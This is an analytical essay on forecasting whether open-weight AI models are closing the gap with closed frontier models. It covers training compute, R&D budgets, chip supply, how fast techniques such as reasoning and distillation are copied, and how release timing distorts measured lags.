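K3 would need about 61 trillion training tokens to match Llama's training compute. That is nearly twice what DeepSeek used for V4 Pro, but it isn't absurd for a model this big. Epoch AI found that the ratio of tokens to active parameters in open-weight models had grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022. The lower half of the range still seems more likely, because a developer that triples its active parameters would also have to more than triple its data to reach the top of the range.

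Raw operation counts also understate K3's effective training compute. Moonshot reports that its new design and training methods turn compute into capability about 2.5 times as efficiently as K2's did. At that rate, a K3 run of 2.1e25 operations would be equivalent to about 5e25 operations of K2-style training. Closed developers improve their methods too, but they don't publish how much efficiency they gain, so outsiders can't calculate an efficiency-adjusted ratio between open and closed models.

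### One run and a whole budget

The final training run is a small part of what a developer spends. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared OpenAI with MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers that had to disclose their spending when they went public in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of the runs by converting FLOP into hours of chip time and multiplying by an hourly rental price.

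| Company | Period | Research and development compute | Share on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

These figures imply that OpenAI spent about 15 times as much as MiniMax on final runs but 35 times as much on research and development compute overall. Comparing only final runs can therefore make a small developer look closer to the frontier than it is. Most of the remaining compute spending goes on experiments, which developers use to find out which ideas work at scale.

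MiniMax's higher share could also mean that a developer that follows others can skip many of the failed experiments and put more of its money into the final run. Such a developer may be able to keep up without matching the others' whole budget. Z.ai doesn't fit this pattern, though its figure covers only the computing services it bought from other companies. Denain and Wu don't draw a conclusion, because the data cover only three companies and the error bars are wide.

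Total compute spending is a still broader measure, since it includes the compute used to serve customers. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, and OpenAI's lead over them was even larger. Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, an essay on the state of open-weight models, argues that Chinese developers can put a larger share of their compute into training because they have had fewer customers. Publishing the weights can also leave more compute for training, because outside hosting companies can then serve the model on their own chips, as Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* describes.

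This advantage shrinks as a model becomes popular. After K3's launch, demand was so high that Moonshot had to stop taking new subscribers.

### Does the compute ratio lead the capability gap?

Epoch AI's table lists both training compute and ECI scores, which allows a crude test. The ratio below is the closed model's compute divided by the open-weight model's. The compute figure for o1, 4e25, is Epoch AI's speculative estimate.

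| Date | Open-weight model | Closed model | Compute ratio | ECI score gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.7 | 1 |
| December 2024 | DeepSeek V3 | o1 | 12 | 10 |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek R1 | o1 | 11 | 3 |
| August 2025 | Qwen3-235B (July version) | GPT-5 | 14 | 4 |
| April 2026 | Kimi K2.6 | GPT-5.5 Pro | Unknown | 8 |

The long-run trend is consistent with the view that more training compute produces more capable models. Meta probably used more compute to train its July 2024 model than Anthropic had used for its own, and the two models' scores were too close to rank them. Since then, closed developers have done the larger training runs and have held a clear lead in capability.

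Epoch AI makes a similar case, noting that many of the important inventions, including reasoning models, came from companies with plenty of compute. Its best guess in April 2026 was that the overall compute gap had not changed much, and that this was why the capability gap hadn't either. This is reasonable, but the data are thin, and because both gaps stayed roughly constant, we can't tell from them which one tends to change first.

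Differences in training compute explain short-run changes in the score gap poorly. Between December 2024 and January 2025, the gap fell from ten points to three while the compute ratio hardly changed. DeepSeek had added step-by-step reasoning to V3 to make R1, which raised total compute by about 6% and ECI by nearly seven points. R1 came close to o1 with perhaps a tenth of the compute, although the o1 estimate assumes that OpenAI built o1 from GPT-4o and used little additional compute.

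The sharp rise in the ratio during 2024 is also misleading, because it came mostly from a change of open-weight leader. DeepSeek V3 scored four ECI points higher than Llama with less than a tenth of the training compute, so the ratio rose because an open-weight developer had become more efficient.

xAI's models show how little a huge run can buy. In July 2025, Grok 4 scored 147.4 and Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3-235B scored 145.8, after about a hundredth of the compute. A month later GPT-5 scored 150 with roughly an eighth of Grok 4's compute. R1 had already edged past both Grok 3 and GPT-4.5 on the same scale, again with about a hundredth of their compute. GPT-4.5 did no step-by-step reasoning, which explains much of its low score, but a forecaster who looked only at FLOP would have got the order wrong.

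The most recent awkward case comes from DeepSeek. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that the new model, which came five months after V4 Pro, performs on par with it after pretraining alone, while using at most 16 billion active parameters instead of 49 billion. Matching V4 Pro's training compute would have taken about 100 trillion tokens. With the 33 trillion used for V4 Pro, the new model would have needed about a third of the compute. These are DeepSeek's own tests, and they compare only the pretrained models, so the finished versions may differ more.

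K3 provides stronger support for compute as a leading indicator. Moonshot more than tripled the number of active parameters from K2.6, which would at least triple training compute unless it cut the training data, and K3 came closer to the frontier than K2.6 had. Interconnects estimated that the gap had shrunk from six to nine months, a disputed figure, to between three and five months. But Moonshot announced K3's size and benchmark scores on the same day, so forecasters could not have used the active parameter count to predict the scores.

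So a single run's compute is at best a coincident indicator for outsiders. It is some evidence of which side can afford to lead for several years, but it indicates very little about the next six months. Company budgets would probably be a better indicator because they include experiments, but no one has a long enough series of them to check. More budget figures may come from stock-market filings, and Denain and Wu expected the next filings to come from OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX.

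### Signs that come before the run

Someone who wants advance warning has to look at how developers get their chips. Denain and Wu's cost formula helps to say how many would matter:

chip-hours = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × share of peak achieved × 3,600)

The H800, a chip that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, has a peak of 9.89e14 FLOP per second at the usual precision. Denain and Wu assume that developers achieve 15 to 35% of the peak in the main stage of training. At 25%, Kimi K2 took about 3.3 million chip-hours, or under $7 million at $2 an hour. For a run lasting 90 days, the formula gives:

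| Size of run | H800s needed for 90 days |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (9.7e24) | 5,000 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (3.8e25) | 20,000 |
| GPT-5 (6.6e25) | 34,000 |
| Grok 4 (5.0e26) | 260,000 |

A training run on 35,000 such chips would probably be the largest ever for an open-weight model, so a report of one would be important news, while a run on 5,000 would be similar to earlier ones. Newer chips each perform more computation, so these thresholds fall in proportion.

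Closed developers are also buying more chips, and Epoch AI expects frontier developers to have data centres with millions of them soon. If closed developers have ten times as much compute as open-weight developers and double it every year, open-weight developers would need almost six years to catch up by tripling theirs every year, or more than three by quadrupling it. Parity in compute within a year or so would take something more sudden, such as a large change in export rules or a decision by one of the richest companies to publish its best weights.

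Open-weight developers may not need equal compute to reach equal capability. Epoch AI weakly guesses that distillation narrows a tenfold disadvantage several times over, so a fall in the ratio from ten to about three could already be enough. These values would point one way or the other:

| Sign | Towards convergence | Towards divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Chip deliveries | Open-weight developers' stock grows faster than the frontier's, with 35,000 or more H800 equivalents on one run | Their stock grows, but more slowly than the frontier's |
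| Export rules | Chinese developers can buy or rent the chips that American ones train on | New limits on renting abroad, or enforcement that stops smuggling |
| Data-centre projects | A developer that publishes its weights secures a site costing tens of billions of dollars | Only closed developers open sites on that scale |
| Fundraising | Open-weight developers raise at least a third as much as OpenAI or Anthropic | They still raise a tenth or less |

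Export rules deserve the most weight for now, because most leading open-weight developers are Chinese and the rules can block them from buying chips they could afford. American controls have limited these developers since 2022. In April 2026, Epoch AI thought the gap between Chinese and American AI was unlikely to narrow much within two or three years, because of the controls and the difficulty of making enough chips in China.

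Fundraising looked even more unequal. In July, Interconnects wrote that Chinese developers had raised orders of magnitude less capital than their American rivals. K3 still came out that month, which is a reason to doubt that capital raised is a very useful indicator over short periods.

Any of these signs can be misleading. A company may use new chips to serve customers rather than for training, which is likely if it has just had to turn subscribers away. Tighter export rules can push developers to find methods that need less compute, so the rules may limit capability less than they limit compute.

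Much of the supply is also hard to see. Chinese developers can rent chips through the cloud, and Interconnects reports that they get meaningful amounts of training compute by skirting export controls. Tom's Hardware's *China's 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3 beats Claude Fable 5 in Frontend Code Arena* found that Moonshot's disclosures pointed to export-grade Nvidia chips and a second supplier that Moonshot did not name. A count of only official Nvidia shipments to China would have missed that second supplier. The lack of reports of a giant open-weight cluster is therefore only weak evidence that nobody is building one.

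## How long open-weight developers take to copy new techniques

Copying a technique has narrowed the gap faster than buying chips has, as DeepSeek showed when it turned V3 into R1. The time it takes to copy a new technique could therefore be a leading indicator, since the capability lag should shrink if copying gets faster. But there are only a few cases to measure, and the copying time in each depends on which events are chosen as the start and end.

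### From o1 to R1

OpenAI introduced step-by-step reasoning with o1-preview on 12 September 2024. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that OpenAI had trained the model to reason this way using reinforcement learning, and that scores rose steadily with more training and with more time spent reasoning. OpenAI did not publish the details of its method. It also hid the model's raw reasoning from users, partly to protect its competitive advantage.

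DeepSeek released R1 and its weights 4.3 months later, but other choices of start and stop give anything from one month to eight and a half:

| Clock starts | Clock stops | Months |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview (12 September 2024) | R1-Lite-Preview, no weights (20 November 2024) | 2.3 |
| o1-preview | QwQ-32B-Preview (27 November 2024) | 2.5 |
| o1-preview | R1 (20 January 2025) | 4.3 |
| o1-preview | R1-0528 (28 May 2025) | 8.5 |
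| Full o1 (version of 17 December 2024) | R1 | 1.1 |
| Full o1 | R1-0528 | 5.3 |

When DeepSeek (2024) launched R1-Lite-Preview, it reported that the model matched o1-preview on two mathematics tests, but it had not yet published the weights. A week later Alibaba released QwQ-32B-Preview, an open-weight model that Willison (2024), in *QwQ*, called clearly inspired by o1.

Whether QwQ counts as a match for o1-preview depends on the test. QwQ scored 50.0% on AIME 2024, an American school mathematics contest, compared with 44.6% for o1-preview. On the science questions of GPQA Diamond, it scored 54.5%, compared with 73.3% for o1-preview. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, above the 74.4% that OpenAI had announced for the full o1, but its 71.5% on GPQA Diamond was slightly below o1-preview's score. Most people would call R1 a match for o1-preview because the GPQA Diamond gap is only three or four questions,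 but a forecasting question that required a higher score on both tests would resolve as "no".

Cloutier and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis measure the 8.5 months up to the release of R1-0528, an updated version of R1, because the original R1 was 12.1 points behind o1 on their own combination of benchmarks. The update raised R1's score on AIME 2025 from 70% to 87.5%, according to SemiAnalysis. The 8.5 months therefore include the time DeepSeek spent improving its reasoning model after it had copied the technique.

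The start date is equally debatable. OpenAI published scores for the full o1 in September, so it must have had a working version before then, but it did not release the model until December. Cloutier and colleagues report that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. They also estimate 114 days between the end of training for Anthropic's Mythos and the release of Fable 5. Counting from the end of training would add months to most estimates, but outsiders seldom know that date.

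### What DeepSeek had to work out

OpenAI had revealed that reinforcement learning could produce long chains of reasoning, but not how to do it. The method that Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe is fairly simple. The model writes 16 answers to a question, and a program gives each one a reward, r, mainly for a correct final result. Each answer then gets an advantage, A, which compares it with the other 15:

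A = (r − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

Suppose four answers are right and earn 1, and twelve are wrong and earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then makes the model more likely to write answers like the right ones, without anyone showing it how to reason. Over 10,400 training steps, the experimental version R1-Zero improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME 2024.

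The method needed a good model to start from. DeepSeek first tried it on small models, with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, and their AIME scores did not improve meaningfully. It worked on larger models, including V3, which DeepSeek had finished by December 2024. A developer without such a model would have needed longer, even with the same idea.

### Does the delay halve each time?

Only Cloutier and colleagues have compared copying times across several techniques. They divide the history of language models into three eras: early scaling, reasoning and agents. They argue that in each era one closed developer makes an advance, then others work out what it did and catch up.

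Each era has a different set of benchmarks. On each benchmark, the era's best result is set to 100 and the others are scaled to match. The composite scores, shown in brackets below, are equally weighted averages of these scaled results and can't be compared between eras.

| Era | Benchmarks | Closed model | Open-weight model that caught up | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early scaling | GSM8K, HumanEval, TriviaQA, MMLU-Pro | GPT-3.5 Turbo (75.7) | Llama 3.1 405B (86) | About 17 |
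| Reasoning | AIME, Humanity's Last Exam and others | o1 | R1-0528 (78) | 8.5 |
| Agents | Terminal-Bench 2.1, BrowseComp-Plus, τ³-banking, DeepSWE | Claude Opus 4.5 | Kimi K2.6 (56.3) | 4.8 |
| Agents | The same | GPT-5.2 | GLM-5.2 (72.4) | 6 |

The early tests covered school mathematics, short programs, trivia and multiple-choice questions. The reasoning tests were competition mathematics and expert-level questions, and the agent tests are long tasks in software, research and customer service. The starting gap also shrank. Llama 2 70B, the first open-weight model to come near the frontier, was 35.8 points behind GPT-3.5 Turbo, while R1 was 12.1 points behind o1.

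From these results, Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the catch-up time halves with each era. This conclusion is much less reliable than their data, which are better than most because the team ran most of the tests themselves and ran the open-weight models on software and hardware from the time of release.

Three eras give only two changes in the lag to measure. The lag first halved, then fell by either 44% or 29%, depending on whether the agent era starts with Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2. Cloutier and colleagues prefer Opus 4.5 because most experts date the era from it, though GPT-5.2 scored higher on their tests. They also credit Claude Code, which Anthropic made generally available in May 2025, as the first product to get agents right. Counting from that release to Kimi K2.6 would give a lag of 11 months, although K2.6 is presumably stronger than the models Claude Code first used.

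They also chose the eras after seeing how events turned out. For early scaling, they could have used GPT-4o, the last closed leader of the era, instead of GPT-3.5 Turbo. GPT-4o scored 95.5, and they count DeepSeek V3, which scored 94.1 about seven months later, as having matched it. The lags would then be 7, 8.5 and 5 to 6 months, with no halving.

The benchmarks are also public, and on private benchmarks the lag has grown since R1. Cloutier and colleagues warn against relying on the scores alone. Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on their composite, but they still prefer Fable for their own work.

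Even if the catch-up time in months has really fallen, the cause may be a faster industry rather than faster copying. In the paper's data, the leading closed developers released a model every 213 days in the first era, every 120 in the second and every 51 in the third. Measured in closed releases, open-weight developers have, if anything, become slower to catch up, taking about 2.4 releases in the first era, 2.2 in the second and 2.9 to 3.6 in the third.

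Nathan Lambert, who writes the Interconnects newsletter and has worked on the Olmo open-weight models, thought a steady lag of six to nine months was most likely (*Open models in perpetual catch-up*, 2026). Five to nine months is a safer starting estimate for the next new technique than the two and a half to three months that another halving would give.

### Protein folding and olympiad mathematics

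In late 2020, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 made a breakthrough in predicting the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. According to Epoch AI, a small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months, with a system called RoseTTAFold. The team knew the broad outline of DeepMind's design but not the detailed architecture or how DeepMind had trained it. DeepMind published those details on 15 July 2021, the same day the RoseTTAFold paper came out.

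On proteins from the contest that made AlphaFold 2 famous, RoseTTAFold scored about 80% for the accuracy of its shapes and AlphaFold 2 about 90%. The seven months therefore measure how long the academics took to get close to AlphaFold 2, and a rule that required an equal score would give a longer lag. The academics used 64 chips for four weeks, about half as much compute as AlphaFold 2. A university could afford that in 2021 but couldn't afford to train a frontier language model today, so the case is better evidence of how fast ideas spread than of how fast anyone can build on them at scale.

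The delay was shorter in one mathematics example, at about four months. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. On 27 November, *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-Math-V2* (Willison, 2025) reported that an open-weight model from DeepSeek had done the same. DeepSeek had the advantage of working on the problems after they were public.

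### How techniques spread

Published papers are the most obvious way for new techniques to spread. Guo and colleagues described the method behind R1 and two approaches that had failed, which saved other developers from trying them. Lambert argues that Chinese developers build on one another's published work more than American ones do, and that Silicon Valley cannot counter this advantage. Closed developers can read the same papers, though, so publication speeds up open and closed developers alike.

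Knowing that something is possible also helps, even without a paper. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, because once one company succeeds, others have a reason to put serious effort into the same problem. Epoch AI has heard a rumour that Anthropic reproduced reasoning models within about two weeks of the o1 announcement. If it is true, DeepSeek spent most of its 4.3 months on something other than having the idea. Researchers who change employer also carry knowledge with them, in both directions.

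Epoch AI points out that a developer who understood a new technique on the day of its release would still need perhaps three months for a new training run, while the leader kept improving. R1 needed much less than a full run because DeepSeek could add reasoning to a model it already had. A technique that changes how developers build the base model should take longer to copy than one they can add afterward.

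Open-weight developers can also buy some of what they need. Much of today's reinforcement learning uses environments, which are practice tasks with an automatic grader. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, says that leading American developers pay very high prices for new environments, and that followers, often Chinese, later buy the same ones at a steep discount. Buying later works best for popular tasks such as coding. Lambert expects open-weight models to struggle more as closed developers move into law, accounting and healthcare, where training data is harder to get.

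### How much distillation helps

A developer can also learn from a stronger model by training on its outputs. The best public evidence comes from DeepSeek's experiments. Guo and colleagues used R1 to generate 800,000 examples, then trained smaller open-weight models on them without reinforcement learning, including four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen. For comparison, they trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model by reinforcement learning alone.

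| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| Qwen 32B, distilled | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Qwen 14B, distilled | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Qwen 7B, distilled | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Qwen 1.5B, distilled | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |
| Qwen 32B, reinforcement learning only | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 |

A 32-billion-parameter model trained by distillation outscored one trained with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on all three tests, including by 26 points on AIME. Distillation also required little data. Epoch AI estimates that the examples came to about 4 billion tokens, whereas DeepSeek had pretrained V3 on 14.8 trillion.

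But every distilled model was worse than R1, and the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, lost most of R1's ability outside routine mathematics. It scored 28.9% on AIME, compared with 9.3% for GPT-4o, but 33.8% on GPQA Diamond, compared with 49.9% for GPT-4o. A developer that looked only at mathematics scores would greatly overestimate what distillation had achieved.

From results like these, Epoch AI estimated that distilling R1 saved pretraining compute severalfold as measured by GPQA Diamond, and by hundreds of times or more as measured by MATH. For broader ability, it looked at Olmo 3, which outperformed the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens. Olmo 3's training involved more than distillation, so Epoch AI treats sixfold as an upper limit on the savings from distillation in that case.

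Based on these results, Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation narrows a tenfold compute gap without closing it. If distillation cut the compute needed by a factor of four, for example, a tenfold disadvantage would effectively shrink to 2.5-fold. That would help explain why open-weight models stay within months of the frontier without passing it. The estimate is rough because one example measures saved tokens, another measures saved pretraining compute, and neither involves a frontier-sized model.

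### The dispute over distillation

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In September, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) accused the same three companies, along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai, of distilling American models, and called distillation the core of their strategy. Stan's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) reported that the agencies also named the models each company had targeted.

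Anthropic and the agencies both call distillation a legitimate technique, but they object that the Chinese companies broke the terms of service and got around restrictions on access. Anthropic notes that leading developers routinely distil their own models into cheaper versions, and DeepSeek (2025) openly invited others to distil R1. Fortune (2026) raised the question of where standard industry practice begins.

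How much the copying contributed matters for forecasting. The alleged quantities are large enough to be useful. Anthropic attributed at least 10 million exchanges to MiniMax, which Epoch AI estimates is around 100 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 tokens per exchange. That is 25 times the data in DeepSeek's experiment with R1 and Qwen, but far less than the trillions of tokens used in pretraining, so the benefit would have come in the later stages of training.

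Accounts of how R1 was trained conflict. The agencies say DeepSeek had been targeting American models' reasoning since at least 2024 to train R1 and V3. Guo and colleagues say they trained the base version of V3 only on ordinary web pages and e-books, though some of those pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models. As a check, they applied reinforcement learning to a Qwen mathematics model from August 2024, before o1 was released. Its AIME score reached 22.3%, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own finished version. This suggests the technique works without any text from o1, but the score is so far below R1's that the check can't rule out outside help for R1.

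Lambert and Brand, in *Open models recap*, accept that Chinese developers distil from closed models, but consider this only one of several factors and think it is becoming less important. They think distillation mostly helps at the start of post-training, when a developer trains the model on good examples, and that it saves the developer a few months in a particular domain. In their view, the strongest abilities come later, from reinforcement learning, where the model has to learn from its own attempts. They add that researchers who try to distil reasoning often find that the strongest model is not the best teacher, for reasons nobody has explained.

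Lambert and Brand also describe an opposing argument from Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery. He thinks distillation is becoming more important because a developer can use a closed model to grade its own model's attempts during reinforcement learning. Lambert and Brand reply that a big run can involve 20 to 40 million attempts, so grading would be too slow and expensive. The cost alone may not rule it out. Grading 30 million attempts would cost $3 million at ten cents each, or $30 million at a dollar each, which is about a fifth of MiniMax's yearly spending on research and development compute. Speed is probably the stronger objection, since the whole run would have to wait for another company's servers.

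On balance, the agencies' claim that distillation is the core of Chinese strategy goes beyond the public evidence. Distillation clearly saves time and compute. But if it were enough, any developer could catch up with GLM-5.2 or K3 by training on their outputs, which their owners can't easily prevent. Lambert and Brand don't expect anyone to catch up this way.

### What to watch

The most useful observation will be how long an open-weight model takes to match the next new technique. Forecasters should decide how to measure this as soon as the closed model appears, so that no one can choose a convenient answer later. They could count from the closed model's public release to the day someone first posts the weights of a model that equals its score on a named held-out benchmark. A match within three months would support the halving claim, and one that took more than nine would suggest that copying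 had become harder.

There may be some warning before an open-weight model matches a closed one. DeepSeek offered R1-Lite-Preview to the public two months before it released R1's weights, and QwQ showed in the meantime that a second company had the technique. A hosted preview or a small open-weight version is therefore a better early sign than a claim that a large model is coming. It also matters whether the technique needs a new base model, because that could add months.

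New techniques seem to arrive often enough for the delay in copying them to matter. Lambert estimates that the focus of benchmarks shifts every 12 to 18 months. If copying takes six months, open-weight models will be behind on the newest kind of task a third to half of the time, even if they catch up each time.

Restricted access could lengthen the delay. Epoch AI notes that closed developers can keep their best models for themselves or for chosen customers, which would prevent others from distilling them. Lambert and Brand expect this to become more common among the most capable models. Competitors could still learn that a new ability is possible, since developers usually announce it.

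Anthropic's release of Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026 offers a test of how much distillation matters, because selected organisations had received Mythos Preview, a model of the same class, two months earlier. If distillation matters a great deal, open-weight developers should match these models after about the usual delay, counted from the public release in June. If it matters little, the delay should run from April. Two months is a small difference, though, and Anthropic may also have used far more compute than open-weight developers can afford, which would lengthen the delay in either case.

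## Release records: how often, how late and how openly models appear

Release dates are the easiest evidence to collect on the gap between open-weight and closed models, because developers announce their releases. They are also easy to misread. Most matter because they change how large the gap looks on a given day, but a company's decision to publish or withhold its best model can change the gap itself.

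### How often models appear

Cloutier and colleagues count one closed frontier release every 213 days in the early scaling era and one every 51 days in the agent era. This doesn't mean closed models now improve four times as fast, because each release may add less. If the frontier rises by 14 ECI points a year, releases 213 days apart would add about 8 points each, and releases 51 days apart about 2.

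Measuring the gap on a single day can mislead, even when the steps are small. Epoch AI's May table has enough scores to follow the gap through early 2026. The backward-looking gap below is measured from the first closed model that scored at least as high as the best open-weight one.

| Date (2026) | New model | Best closed | Best open-weight | Score gap | Backward-looking gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
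| 27 January | Kimi K2.5 (open-weight) | 154.2 | 148.2 | 6.0 | 5.7 months |
| 5 February | GPT-5.3-Codex (closed) | 155.9 | 148.2 | 7.7 | 6.0 months |
| 19 February | Gemini 3.1 Pro (closed) | 156.6 | 148.2 | 8.4 | 6.4 months |
| 5 March | GPT-5.4 Pro (closed) | 157.7 | 148.2 | 9.5 | 6.9 months |
| 20 April | Kimi K2.6 (open-weight) | 157.7 | 151.6 | 6.1 | 5.0 months |
| 23 April | GPT-5.5 Pro (closed) | 159.4 | 151.6 | 7.8 | 5.1 months |

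Each closed release widened the score gap, and each Kimi release narrowed it. The backward-looking gap reached 8.4 months on 19 April and fell to 5.0 the next morning.

The score gap between open-weight and closed models was almost identical on the days that K2.5 and K2.6 came out, at 6.0 and 6.1 points. An analyst who looked on 5 March could have wrongly reported that open-weight models were falling behind, and one who looked on 20 April that they were catching up.

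Comparing one open-weight release day with another is a quick way around the problem. Averaging over several months, as Epoch AI did to get its 8 points, is better because it uses every day. But the average depends on how often open-weight developers set a new record:

average lag ≈ lag on release day + half the time between open-weight records

K2.6 came out 83 days after K2.5. If open-weight developers set a record every 83 days and are always five months behind when they do, the average lag is about 6.4 months. If they set one every 41 days, it falls to 5.7 months, even though each new model is still five months behind when it appears. More frequent releases benefit users, but they aren't evidence that open-weight developers are catching up faster.

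Counting all releases works less well than counting only records. DeepSeek's news page (2025), which the company has kept up to date, lists eight model releases from V3 in December 2024 to V3.2 in December 2025, or one every 49 days. That is about the same pace as OpenAI and Anthropic in the agent era. Most were updates to V3 or R1, and two came out a week apart. DeepSeek then released no new model for 144 days before previewing V4, the largest version of which took more than twice as much training compute as V3.2. Judged by release counts, that gap could have looked like a stall.

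Closed developers set three new records between K2.5 and K2.6. If they start to set five or six between open-weight records, and the score gap on open-weight release days also grows, the two sides are diverging. Fewer closed records and a shrinking gap would point to convergence. Either change alone is weak evidence, because a developer can split the same improvement into any number of releases.

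### How long developers hold back finished models

Release dates also don't show how long a developer has had a model. Selected organisations got Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, 63 days before the public got Fable 5, a model of the same class. Anthropic's staff had access 105 days before the public did.

Held-back models usually make the public gap look smaller than the true one, since closed developers tend to hold models for longer. The relationship is simple:

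true lag = public lag + closed holding time − open-weight holding time

The true lag here is the time between the two developers finishing models of equal ability. Suppose an open-weight model comes out five months after the closed model it matches. If the closed developer held its model for 114 days before release, as Cloutier and colleagues estimate for Mythos and Fable 5, and the open-weight developer held its own for two weeks, the true lag is a little over eight months.

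If holding times never changed, the public lag would be too short but would still move in the right direction. But if closed developers began to hold every model for two months longer before release, the public lag would soon shrink by two months, and open-weight developers would appear to be catching up even if they were not.

Cloutier and colleagues discuss a version of this objection, that extra safety testing at OpenAI and Anthropic has made recent catch-up times look too short. They answer that long delays are not new, because OpenAI held GPT-4 for 218 days before releasing it. If GPT-4 and Mythos are typical, holding times have fallen by more than three months, from 218 days to 114, so the public lag should have grown relative to the true lag. Two models are weak evidence of a trend, though. The 114-day figure is also based on the assumption that Anthropic finished training Mythos in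 mid-February, and counting only to the restricted launch in April would cut it to about 51 days.

Benchmark tables don't solve the problem, because outsiders can't test models they don't have access to. Epoch AI's table lists Google DeepMind's "AI co-mathematician" as "Unreleased" and gives it no ECI score, so it doesn't affect the measured frontier, however good it is.

Intervention by the American government also makes the release record harder to interpret. According to Lawfare, the Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, three days after the launch of Fable 5. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

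For those 19 days, the gap would have been smaller if measured by the models people could use, but unchanged if measured by first release dates. No open-weight developer had done anything to reduce it. Kimi K3 came out on 16 July, 37 days after Fable 5 first went on sale and 15 days after Anthropic restored the withdrawn models. Either starting date is defensible, so forecasting question writers need to specify whether a withdrawn or restricted model still counts as part of the frontier.

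A growing delay between a closed developer's first internal use of a model and its general release is a sign of divergence, even though it makes the published gap look smaller. A shorter delay can make open-weight models seem to fall behind when their developers are no further behind than before.

### From announcement to downloadable weights

Open-weight developers have delays too. In the second half of 2026, the largest Chinese models usually appeared first as a hosted service, and the weights followed about two weeks later.

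| Model | Announced | Weights published | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 16 July | 27 July (planned) | 11 days |
| GLM-5.3 | 14 August | 28 August | 14 days |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 27 August | 27 August | None |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 23 October | By 5 November | 13 days at most |

Z.ai gave an unusual reason for delaying GLM-5.3. The company said the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it needed two weeks to test and strengthen the safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai's own ExploitBench scores rose from 24.4 for GLM-5.2 to 54.4 for GLM-5.3, reports KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026), which adds that outsiders cannot tell what Z.ai achieved in those two weeks. The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash had no such delay. Z.ai had already tested it in public under the name Ox Alpha, according to TechNode's *Zhipu identifies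 Ox Alpha as GLM-5.3-Flash and releases model weights* (2026).

A two-week wait for a model's weights is short compared with a lag of four to six months, but it can decide a question that has a deadline. Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) reported that K3.1 Pro scored 55 on the Artificial Analysis Index on 23 October. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58, while GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon all scored 53. In Willison's view, no open-weight model had come so close to the top, but K3.1 Pro's weights weren't out yet. Moonshot had promised them by 4 November, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported on 5 November that they had been released. A question that closed on 31 October and required published weights would have had to exclude the model.

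The October scores also can't be compared with those from the summer. K3 scored 60 in August, more than any of these newer models, so Artificial Analysis has presumably revised its index again.

The downloadable weights sometimes differ from the model that people tested at launch. Meta, for example, gave its open-weight Muse Spark extra safety training. Some developers also weaken a model on purpose. Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot cut hacking data before it released the model's weights. If other developers do the same, the gap between open and closed models could widen in hacking while staying the same in general ability, and scores from a hosted version won't reliably show what the downloadable version can do.

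Z.ai delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights because the model was close to the frontier in a dangerous skill. The delay is therefore evidence of convergence in capability, not of a retreat from openness. Signs of divergence would be delays of several months, missed deadlines, or launches that promise weights without giving a date.

### Who still publishes their best model

The open-weight frontier depends on the single best open-weight model, so one company's decision can move it a long way. Meta released Muse Spark on 8 April 2026 through its own service only. In Epoch AI's table it scored 155.1, which is 3.5 points more than Kimi K2.6. Had Meta published the weights, the score gap on 23 April would have been about 4 points instead of 8, with no change in what anyone knew how to build. (Muse Spark's score is uncertain, with an interval from 151.5 to 163.7.)

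Companies change their minds often, as Epoch AI noted in April:

| Developer | Earlier position | Latest known decision |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Published its best model, Llama 3.1 405B (July 2024) | Published Muse Spark 1.2 but kept Muse Wonder closed (October 2026) |
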